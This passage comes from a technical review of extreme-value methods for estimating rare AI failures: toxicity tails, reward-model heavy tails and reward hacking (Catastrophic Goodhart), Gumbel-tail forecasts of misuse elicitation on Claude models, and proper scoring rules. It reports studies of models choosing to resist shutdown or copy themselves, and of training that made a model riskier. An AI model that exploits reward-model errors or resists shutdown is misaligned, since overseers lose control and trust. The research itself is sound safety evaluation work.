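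In the full runs, with the threshold at the 95th percentile, the four estimates of ξ lay between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails. An estimate above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for a score that can't exceed 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for three of the four models. At the 99th percentile, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo dropped to −1.01, and 14% of its scores above that threshold were over 0.9. Detoxify gives very different toxic texts almost the same score, just below 1.

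Zhou blamed this pile-up and converted each score s to its *logit*, ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile, all four models then passed the Anderson–Darling test, with ξ between −0.18 and 0, so the tails no longer appeared heavy.

The pile-up may be only part of the explanation. Most scores were close to 0, where a probability is roughly the exponential of its logit, and taking exponentials turns an exponential tail into a power law. The same outputs can therefore have a light tail as logits and a heavy tail as probabilities. A toxicity score has no natural unit, so its tail index depends partly on the choice of scale.

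Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, the estimates for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and the pair passed every check except stability. Qwen's estimate at that threshold was the only positive one in the model's scan, and it changed by more than 0.05 at a neighbouring threshold. Someone who had tried only the 97th percentile would have reported the difference as real.

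Zhou's final comparison used the 99th percentile. The same pair was the only one with equivalent means and tail averages. Its two estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou concluded that the tail index added nothing in this setting, but acknowledged relying on one pair and choosing the 99th percentile after seeing the data.

The null result is also limited by sample size. At the 99th percentile, 30,000 prompts leave only about 300 excesses per model, fewer than Zhou's own minimum of 500. By the sample-size formula, 300 excesses are enough to detect a difference of about 0.23, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of 0.10 or 0.15 between these two models.

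Zhou also rescored the outputs by how improbable their wording was under another language model. The generalized Pareto distribution did not fit these scores for any of the models. Many of the highest scores belonged to computer code, website boilerplate and stray formatting, which are different kinds of text from ordinary prose rather than more extreme versions of it.

### Slopes borrowed from earthquakes

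Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, came to a more favourable conclusion about the shape of the tail. Language models graded the factual errors of 21 open-weight models on 10,000 questions, in half-point steps up to 4, the score for confident invention. Wang then borrowed a rule from seismology, in which the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude m falls by a constant factor for each unit of magnitude:

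log₁₀ N = a − b × m

A small slope b means that a relatively large share of errors are severe. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had nearly equal error rates but clearly different slopes when the scores were based on human ratings, and 31 did when language models graded the errors.

This is compatible with Zhou. The earthquake rule describes an exponential tail, where ξ is 0 and the scale is 0.43/b, so Wang compared how quickly tails of one type fall, while Zhou asked whether the tails were of different types.

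Wang's comparisons depend heavily on the cut-off above which errors count towards the slope, which an algorithm chose separately for each model. Wang's leading example contrasts DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B. Their cut-offs in the model-graded results were 0.5 and 2.5, so DeepSeek's slope describes all of its errors, while Ministral's describes only its worst. When every model had the same cut-off, 38 pairs of models were distinguishable at a cut-off of 2, but only two at a cut-off of 3. Merging the nine severity levels into five also produced a ranking of models almost unrelated to the original.

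Wang also tested extrapolation directly by fitting each model's slope to its errors on easy questions and predicting how many errors of severity 3 or more it would make on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and came within a factor of 1.5 only for the other four. The average slope was nearly the same on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every severity, which a fit to easy questions can't predict.

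The severe errors were also of a different kind. Failures to recall a fact made up 71% of the mildest errors that human raters examined but only 14% of the most severe, while fabrications rose from none to 39%. A curve fitted mainly to failures of recall therefore has little bearing on how often a model fabricates.

### Heavy tails in reward models

An earlier use of tail estimates concerned the training of chat assistants. Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict human ratings of answers, then train the assistant to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they also penalize the assistant for drifting from the original version. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new assistant's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become.

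Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original probability of a reward above t was t^(−3), so that one answer in a billion earned more than 1,000. If training raises that share to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 1 or more, and the penalty is about 0.001 × ln(0.001/10^(−9)) = 0.014. Making one answer in a million earn more than a million raises the average just as much, but the penalty is only about 0.00003. If the original probability was e^(−t) instead, the penalty is about 1 in both cases.

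When rewards are heavy-tailed, an assistant can achieve an enormous average reward while hardly changing its behavior. If the extreme rewards come from the reward model's mistakes, users gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues also proved that loosening the penalty lets real quality rise without limit if the mistakes are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, though they doubt the second condition holds in practice.

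They then examined the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did Pythia's rewards for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were heavy-tailed. Their Hill estimate was about 0.20, but Hill's estimator can't return a negative number, so a positive value is weak evidence of a heavy tail unless it stays steady as the threshold changes, and this one fluctuated.

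The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add a penalty of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They searched only a tiny part of the possible text, so they could not rule out worse cases. Another limitation is that they measured the tail of the reward, while their theorem about failure without any gain in quality concerns the tail of the reward model's mistakes.

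A ξ near 0 would not settle the question either. Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, and the lognormal distribution's tail does so even though its ξ is 0.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised the rewards to powers of 6 to 10, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. When they trained a small Qwen model on these rewards with a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, but the score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi divergence penalty, which more strongly punishes large increases in the probability of particular answers, the separate score levelled off instead of collapsing.

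In another experiment, they trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that the reward model rates highly. The rewards were heavy-tailed without artificial stretching, and the separate score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty. The experiment supports the general worry more than the theorem, because it measured rewards for the outputs of a model in training, while the theorem concerns the model before training. It also shows that rewards with a light tail on ordinary text can become heavy-tailed once training starts to search for the reward model's weaknesses.

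### Independent draws from one stable population

The basic limit theorems require independent draws from a distribution that does not change. Rainfall meets neither condition, because storms last for days and summers differ from winters. Hydrologists often keep only the highest value from each cluster of extremes and analyse seasons separately. Belzile and Davison found that ignoring dependence between neighbouring values can badly bias estimates of return levels.

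Language-model tests have similar problems. Treating paraphrases of one request as independent makes the interval for ξ too narrow. A new model version or a sudden influx of users with different questions creates a new population. An evaluator can fit each language, topic or model version separately, but each fit then has less data.

The sample must also include the kinds of tasks that produce the highest scores in use, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out. Random draws from the right population do not guarantee this if those tasks are rare, and a successful check on held-out data from the same source does not guarantee it either. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst elicitation probability among unseen queries, and the predictions held up. But they had randomly divided 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests between the unseen set and the set they predicted from,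 so practically every request in the first set also appeared, worded differently, in the second.

Suppose an evaluator scores 10,000 outputs and fits an exponential tail with σ = 1 to the top 1%. The model also has a separate fault, perhaps triggered by an unusual file format, that once in 100,000 outputs produces one that scores 100 above the threshold. The test has about a 90% chance of containing no such output. If it contains none, the excesses would fit the curve well and ξ would be stable across thresholds. The fitted probability of an output that severe would be 0.01 × e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^46, but the true probability is 1 in 100,000.

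## Forecasting the riskiest query at deployment scale

Jones and colleagues applied extreme value theory to elicitation probabilities, the chances that particular queries produce an unwanted behaviour. Unlike a toxicity score, a probability means the same thing for every model. An assistant may refuse all 1,000 test queries and still have a higher probability of complying with some than with others. The method extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to estimate the probability for the riskiest query among the much larger number that users will send.

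### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method, after the limiting distribution of maxima when the tail index is 0. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p into an *elicitation score*, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
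4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The formula for Q(n) comes from setting S = 1/n. The paper prints it with the wrong sign on b.

In an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% at least 0.001. The corresponding scores are −2.22 and −1.93, and the line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For n = 100,000, Q(n) is −1.36, a probability of about 0.02. If users send 100,000 similar queries, the riskiest should produce the behaviour about once in 50 tries.

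The same calculation is easier with p written as a power of ten, because each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by a constant. In the example, the exponent goes from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, and then to −2.25 and −1.69. The forecast therefore approaches 1 but never exceeds it. A straight line through the ordinary logarithms of p would give 0.1 for the one-in-100,000 query and 10, an impossible probability, for the one-in-10-million query.

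The forecast depends heavily on a few high scores. The table shows what happens in the example if the probability at the top 0.1% is halved or doubled while the probability at the top 1% stays at 0.0001.

| Number of queries | 0.0005 at the top 0.1% | 0.001 at the top 0.1% | 0.002 at the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 0.014 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
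| 1 billion | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Jones and colleagues justify assuming an exponential tail for ψ by analogy with model training. A language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used to train it. Searching through more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so a similar law might hold. The analogy is a reason to try the straight line, but only tests can show whether real tails follow it.

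### Three measures of deployment risk

The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that users send. Jones and colleagues forecast it by converting Q(n) to a probability. The actual maximum varies between sets of queries and would exceed even a perfectly estimated Q(n) about 63% of the time, because each of the n queries has a one-in-n chance of exceeding it.

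The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries that routinely produce the behaviour, meaning their elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. An evaluator finds it by using the line in reverse, from a score to a share. In the example, log S is −15.7 at p = 0.1, so about one query in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 0.1.

Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure in n queries, by simulating the n queries. They draw most of the elicitation probabilities from the measured ones, take the rare high values from the fitted line, and combine them all to get the forecast.

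In the example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour. But if the line holds throughout the top 1% of queries, those queries together have about a 40% chance of producing it at least once.

### Tests on Claude models

The main tests concerned instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the information. Jones and colleagues divided these into small evaluation sets, mostly of 100 to 1,000 queries, and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had no chat training.

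For most tests, p was the probability that the model would answer with one particular sentence containing the dangerous fact. The researchers could compute this from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal fit, which matches a bell curve to all the elicitation scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Test | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
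|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst query: average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, worst query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency: average error in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk from 1,000 queries: average error in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst query: average error in probability | 0.05 | 0.12 |
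| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency: average error in powers of ten | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Across all settings in the misuse tests, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The overall average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were very small.

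The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal fit barely improved. Jones and colleagues also report a higher success rate, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Each of these forecasts uses nearly all the queries for a substance, so there can have been at most one for each substance and model, or 76 in total.

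For safety, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated less than half as often as the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues treat a method as unbiased if it underestimates 50% of the time. But an exact Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, so the Gumbel-tail method's rate of 34% suggests that its fitted lines ran well above the true tail.

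The gap between the methods was widest for behaviour frequency. A moderate error in the forecast probability becomes a very large error in the estimated number of queries needed to reach a given level.

In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries per substance, and measured the share that contained a telling keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 when they assumed that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the evaluation set. When the worst query's share exceeded 0.5 in deployment but not in the evaluation set, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

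These errors look much smaller than those in the main tests, but their possible range was also smaller. With at most 500 answers per query, the smallest nonzero share the researchers could measure was 1 in 500, while the probability of an exact sentence can be many powers of ten lower. A keyword can also appear in an answer that gives no usable instructions.

The tests of misaligned choices covered ordinary use rather than attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt an assistant to a task such as sales or medical advice. The researchers gave the model 107 two-way choices about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. One was whether to resist a temporary shutdown for an update. In these tests, p was the probability that the model gave the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

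The average error of 0.05 in the table includes many easy cases, in which at least one system prompt in the evaluation set had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In cases where no prompt had done this, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined results across groups of ten questions, the two methods had similar errors. They also point out that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended tasks.

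Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a choice between Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes many cheap attacks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which writes fewer but better ones. In 63% of cases, the forecasts identified the model that would find the riskier query, compared with 54% for always picking the same model. When the two models' results differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

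### From simulated to real deployments

The main misuse tests looked for one exact sentence, so an answer that gave the same instructions in a different order would count as harmless. Angell and colleagues criticise relying on handmade target sentences and instead suggest importance-sampled elicitation probabilities, which cover any answer that a grader considers harmful.

The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same source. For each substance in the main tests, one model wrote all 100,000 queries from one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than messages from real users. Jones and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts hold when the distribution of queries changes, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They suggest repeating the forecast on recent queries during deployment, which would at least keep the sample up to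 date.

No test extrapolated more than about three powers of ten beyond the evaluation set, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion means six. Jones and colleagues point out that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on their graph, where each power of ten is a short step. But each additional power of ten also makes the deployment more likely to include a kind of query that the evaluation lacked.

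Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with elicitation probabilities for harmful answers in general, which removes the problem of the exact sentence. They estimated the chance that at least one of n unseen queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold:

chance = 1 − (share of queries at or below the threshold)^n

For example, if 20 of 2,318 evaluation queries are above the threshold, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one is about 58%. The predictions matched the results on unseen queries well at a range of thresholds.

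This test was much easier, however, because the simulated deployment was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and both contained paraphrases of practically every request. The forecast was therefore closer to filling gaps within one collection of prompts than to extrapolating beyond it. The result supports using estimated probabilities of harm as inputs, but it provides little evidence about deployments a thousand times larger than the evaluation set.

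### Why the forecasts miss

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces the Gumbel-tail method's error to noise in the ranking of the highest scores, curvature in the tail, and kinds of input missing from the evaluation set.

Ranking the test scores gives only a noisy estimate of how rare the highest ones are. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event and the tenth-highest as about one in 100. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, their true rarities are about one in 1,780 and one in 105. Because the method underestimates how rare the highest score is, the fitted line makes risk rise too quickly with the number of queries, and the forecast tends to be too high.

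This bias exists even when the tail is perfectly straight. The researchers' main language-model test used 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts. With those numbers, the bias would make the average forecast equal to the expected worst case among about 2.7 times as many deployment prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias, but the random error remains. Jones and colleagues had already noticed that forecasts in their red-teaming tests were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

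An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes over-prediction as the safer kind of error. The later version qualifies this. The size of the excess varies with the shape of the tail and the sizes of the two sets, so a developer can't rely on it as a safety margin. It is better to make an accurate forecast and then add a margin of known size.

Curvature makes the forecast too high if scores grow more slowly towards the extremes than the fitted line does, and too low if they grow faster. Fitting more than ten scores reduces the ranking noise but can increase the error from curvature, because the line has to cover more of the tail.

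The most serious problem is kinds of input that are missing from the evaluation. Like the file-format fault in the earlier example, they can make the forecast far too low without any sign of the error in the evaluation results. Changing the forecasting formula can't fix this, because the scores of ordinary queries may contain no information about the unusual ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real English prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive terms. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The true probability for the worst prompt was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by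 model size.

Those factors are worse than an evaluator should normally expect, because each is the median result at the deployment size where that model's shortfall was largest. The evaluation sets also had only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the set, which is hardly a tail. Another test used the smallest Qwen model and a similar collection of prompts to forecast for ten times as many deployment prompts as evaluation prompts. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts but too high with 25,000. The evidence shows that the method sometimes seriously under-predicts on natural prompts, but not that it is always biased in that direction.

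### Training a model to be forecastable

The shape of the tail depends on the model as well as the queries, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

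A model could also reduce the forecast error by becoming more dangerous. In an early trial without a safeguard, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. As a safeguard, the main version of the method ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk score. Drawing a new random split at every step was also important, because with a fixed split the safeguard made the model safer but the forecast worse.

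In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the typical forecast error on new passwords from a factor of nearly 60 to less than 2. Directly training the model not to leak the password improved the forecast much less, and so did correcting the original model's forecasts with a formula fitted to past errors.

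The training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. A leak is then practically impossible, so the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters. Directly training the model not to leak lowered the probability about as much, so any advantage of the new method would have to come from cases where some real risk remains.

In a second experiment, an agent moved through small grid mazes, a few of which were full of traps. The method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to score higher. After a further correction based on past errors, the method reduced it by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for the alternative.

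The first attempt to use the method on the toxic WildChat prompts damaged the models. Schwarzer and Niekum had added a penalty for changing the model's normal behaviour, but it acted on the first token of the hidden reasoning instead of that of the reply. The forecasts became more accurate, but the models the researchers checked gave no usable replies to ordinary prompts, and most replies consisted of asterisks. The researchers do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

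They then tried a gentler version, which corrects the penalty, discourages large changes in the risk scores and allows a score to rise again if training has lowered it too far. On WildChat, it reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error, measured in powers of ten, fell by a little less than half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This result is more modest than the one from the password game but more useful, because the model stayed nearly the same.

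A model trained to do well on one measurement may learn to do well only on that measurement. The risk score in the password game depends only on the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. In the same version of the game, training also improved the forecasts of five related methods that were not used in training.

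These checks do not address a change in the kinds of queries the model receives. Training gives the model a regular tail on the training prompts and similar ones, but a new style of attack may not fit the same line. A developer who has seen the forecast succeed repeatedly on familiar prompts may also trust it too much on unfamiliar ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested one change of this sort. They drew the evaluation sets only from the mildest family of password prompts and the deployment sets from the other families. This made the original model's forecasts much worse, and training improved them by about as large a factor as before. But the training used the same mismatch, with samples from the harsher families, so the model was trained on exactly the change it was tested on. The researchers say the experiment does not test an unforeseen shift.

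They also prove that a close overall match between test queries and real ones gives little protection. Suppose the two populations are identical except that two in every million real queries use a new attack. Common measures of the difference between the distributions would be close to zero. Yet a million real queries would include about two of these attacks, and the worst could be far riskier than any forecast based on the test queries.

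An evaluator can do better with a limit on how much the tail itself differs between the test and real use. If queries above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, the evaluator can roughly compensate by forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.02 to 0.05. The evaluator has to base the limit on knowledge of how people will use or attack the system, because the test queries contain no information about the kinds of query they lack.

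## Scoring rules that emphasise severe outcomes

Jones and colleagues could check each forecast against a probability they had measured. A developer forecasting incidents in public use usually sees only whether a severe incident happened in, say, a given week. One week can't show whether a forecast of 1% was right. Over many weeks, a suitable scoring rule will on average give a better score to the forecaster whose probabilities were closer to the truth.

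### Proper scores

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In this section the number is a penalty, so lower is better, although Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite convention. A rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse expected score. In symbols, let S(F, y) be the penalty for forecast F when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, whenever the outcome Y follows distribution G,

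E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every forecast F

Some natural-looking scores fail this condition. Suppose severe incidents happen in 1% of weeks, and a company penalises its forecasters by the distance between the stated probability p and the result y, which is 1 for an incident and 0 for a quiet week. The expected penalty is 0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.99 × p, which is lowest at p = 0. An honest forecaster therefore does worse on average than one who says that incidents never happen. Squaring the distance fixes this, giving the *Brier score*, (p − y)², whose expected value is lowest at p = 0.01.

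The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, or of the probability density if the outcome is continuous. It has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives incidents zero probability gets an infinite penalty when the first one occurs.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the Brier score from a yes/no event to a whole distribution of severity. If F(z) is the forecast probability that severity will be z or less, then

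CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared term is the Brier score for one question, whether severity will stay at or below z. The CRPS adds up these scores over all values of z, so it has the same units as severity. For a forecast that names a single value with certainty, it equals the absolute error.

### The forecaster's dilemma

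Suppose severity is 10 in 1% of weeks and 0 in the rest. Forecaster A gives a disaster a 1% chance every week, B says there will never be one, and C predicts one every week. After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it, and C did. If the company averages only the scores from disaster weeks, C gets a perfect score and A does almost as badly as B.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how common it is to judge forecasters only on disasters. Under that kind of judgement, predicting disaster every time becomes a good strategy. Newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis, but paid little attention to their other predictions. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted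 the scientists three years later.

Lerch and colleagues also simulated the problem. Each of 10,000 outcomes was the sum of a signal that forecasters could know and unpredictable noise with twice the signal's variance. The perfect forecaster knew the signal. A second forecaster ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution. An "extremist" knew the signal but raised every forecast by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

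| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster when only the highest outcomes are counted. This reversal disappears if the signal is strong enough, because the perfect forecaster then predicts even the extremes closely.

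It also appeared in real data when Lerch and colleagues compared four models that forecast US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters changed over time was the best over all quarters, but a simpler model with fixed parameters beat it for both variables on the most extreme tenth of quarters. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models even appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

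A gentler approach would be to keep every week but give disasters more weight. That fails too. Suppose the company multiplies the Brier score by 99 in disaster weeks and by 1 in quiet weeks. For a forecaster who says p, the expected penalty is

0.01 × 99 × (1 − p)² + 0.99 × 1 × p² = 0.99 × [(1 − p)² + p²]

This is lowest at p = 0.5, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 50%. In general, the best report is the probabilities the forecaster believes, multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to 1. In the extreme case, counting only disasters gives quiet weeks a weight of zero, so the best report is 100%.

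### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, avoided the problem by moving the weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* emphasises severities above a threshold t by setting w(z) to 1 from t upwards and to 0 below it. Each z is a separate yes/no question, and w(z) is its weight. Because the weights are fixed before the outcome is known, answering every question honestly is still the best strategy. Weeks without severe outcomes are scored too, so false alarms worsen the score. *Weighted scoring rules*, in the manual for the scoringrules software, quotes an earlier remark that experimenters could give more weight to values of particular interest. The idea goes back to Matheson and Winkler in 1976.

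An equivalent form is easier to compute. The evaluator replaces every value below the threshold with the threshold itself, in both the forecast and the outcome, and calculates the ordinary CRPS. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

twCRPS(F, y) = E|max(X, t) − max(y, t)| − ½ × E|max(X, t) − max(X′, t)|

This suits forecasts that consist of a set of simulated outcomes. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) uses it for rain forecasts made of 20 simulated radar images. On the radar scale, all values far below the rain threshold mean no rain, but differences among them dominated the ordinary CRPS.

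In the example with forecasters A, B and C, a threshold of 5 changes a severity of 0 to 5 and leaves a severity of 10 at 10. In a disaster week, A's forecast is on average 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 away from the outcome. Half the average distance between two draws from the forecast is 0.01 × 0.99 × 5 = 0.0495, so A's score is 4.95 − 0.0495 = 4.9005. The same method gives the other scores.

| Forecaster | Quiet week | Disaster week | Expected score |
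|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1% | 0.0005 | 4.9005 | 0.0495 |
| B: never | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |
| C: always | 5 | 0 | 4.95 |

C still has the best score in a disaster week, but C's expected score is about 100 times as bad as A's.

With only two possible severities, the ordinary CRPS ranks forecasters the same way, since every score is exactly twice as large. The threshold matters when forecasters also differ about mild outcomes. Suppose severity is 0 in 69% of weeks, 1 in 30% and 10 in 1%. Forecaster D gives the correct probability for mild incidents but zero probability for disasters, while E is right about disasters but expects mild incidents in only 10% of weeks.

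| Forecaster | Expected CRPS | Expected threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| D: 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.304 | 0.0500 |
| E: 89%, 10%, 1% | 0.343 | 0.0495 |

D scores better on the ordinary CRPS because E's error in the probability of mild incidents is twenty times D's error in the probability of disasters, but E scores better with a threshold of 5.

### How many cases a comparison takes

E wins by only 1%, the same margin by which A beats B. Each quiet week favours B by 0.0005 and each disaster favours A by 0.0995, so A scores better than B only if more than one week in 200 has a disaster. There is a 37% chance that no disaster happens in the first 100 weeks, in which case B, who denies the risk, has the better score.

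Forecasters usually compare average scores with the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which divides the mean difference by its standard error. The standard deviation of the weekly difference between A and B is 0.00995, and the mean is 0.0005. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.00995² / 0.0005² ≈ 3,100 weeks

That is 60 years, with about 31 disasters. The test needs about the same number of disasters however rare they are, so if they happened once in a million cases, it would need about 31 million cases.

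Lerch and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with 100 outcomes. When the true distribution had a heavy tail, raising the threshold made the weighted scores more likely to favour the wrong, lighter-tailed forecast. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast with the smaller tail probability always gets the better score. They concluded that weighted scores offer little extra statistical power. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, the best possible test compares the probabilities they gave to all the outcomes, and a test based on the ordinary log score comes close to that.

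Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, defend the weighted scores. Someone who uses a threshold wants to ignore errors below it, as an insurer who covers only disasters would ignore E's error about mild incidents. In the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, every forecast was correct in the lower half of the range, so ignoring that half could not help. Holzmann and Klar compared a forecast that was wrong only in the lower half with one that was equally wrong, but only in the upper half. The unweighted scores could not separate the two, but the weighted scores ranked the forecast with the correct upper half higher. Some weighted scores lost this ability when the threshold was so high that few outcomes exceeded it.

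They also proved that the *censored likelihood score* gives the most powerful test of this kind. It groups all outcomes below the threshold as "not severe" and then applies the log score. Suppose B forecasts 1 in 10,000 instead of "never". By the same approximation as before, the censored likelihood score needs about 1,300 weeks to separate A from B, while the threshold-weighted CRPS needs about 3,200. The drawback is that a single disaster can dominate the average if a forecaster gave it almost no chance.

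Holzmann and Klar tried the scores on 1,525 daily returns of Deutsche Bank shares. They compared two models that differed in whether the random shocks could be skewed. The ordinary CRPS and log score showed no significant difference. For the larger losses, which made up about 30% of days, the censored likelihood score favoured the skewed model with a test statistic of 2.38, above the 1.96 needed for significance. The threshold-weighted CRPS also favoured the skewed model, but its statistic of 1.38 was not significant. Since they tried several scores and thresholds, this is only modest evidence for the skewed model, but it shows that the choice of score can determine whether a comparison finds a significant difference.

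### Forecasts that are a single number

Many forecasters give one number instead of a distribution. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to know whether a new rainfall system beats its old one in heavy rain. The operators of the new system see the old system's forecast before they issue their own. Every obvious way of picking the heavy-rain hours invites manipulation:

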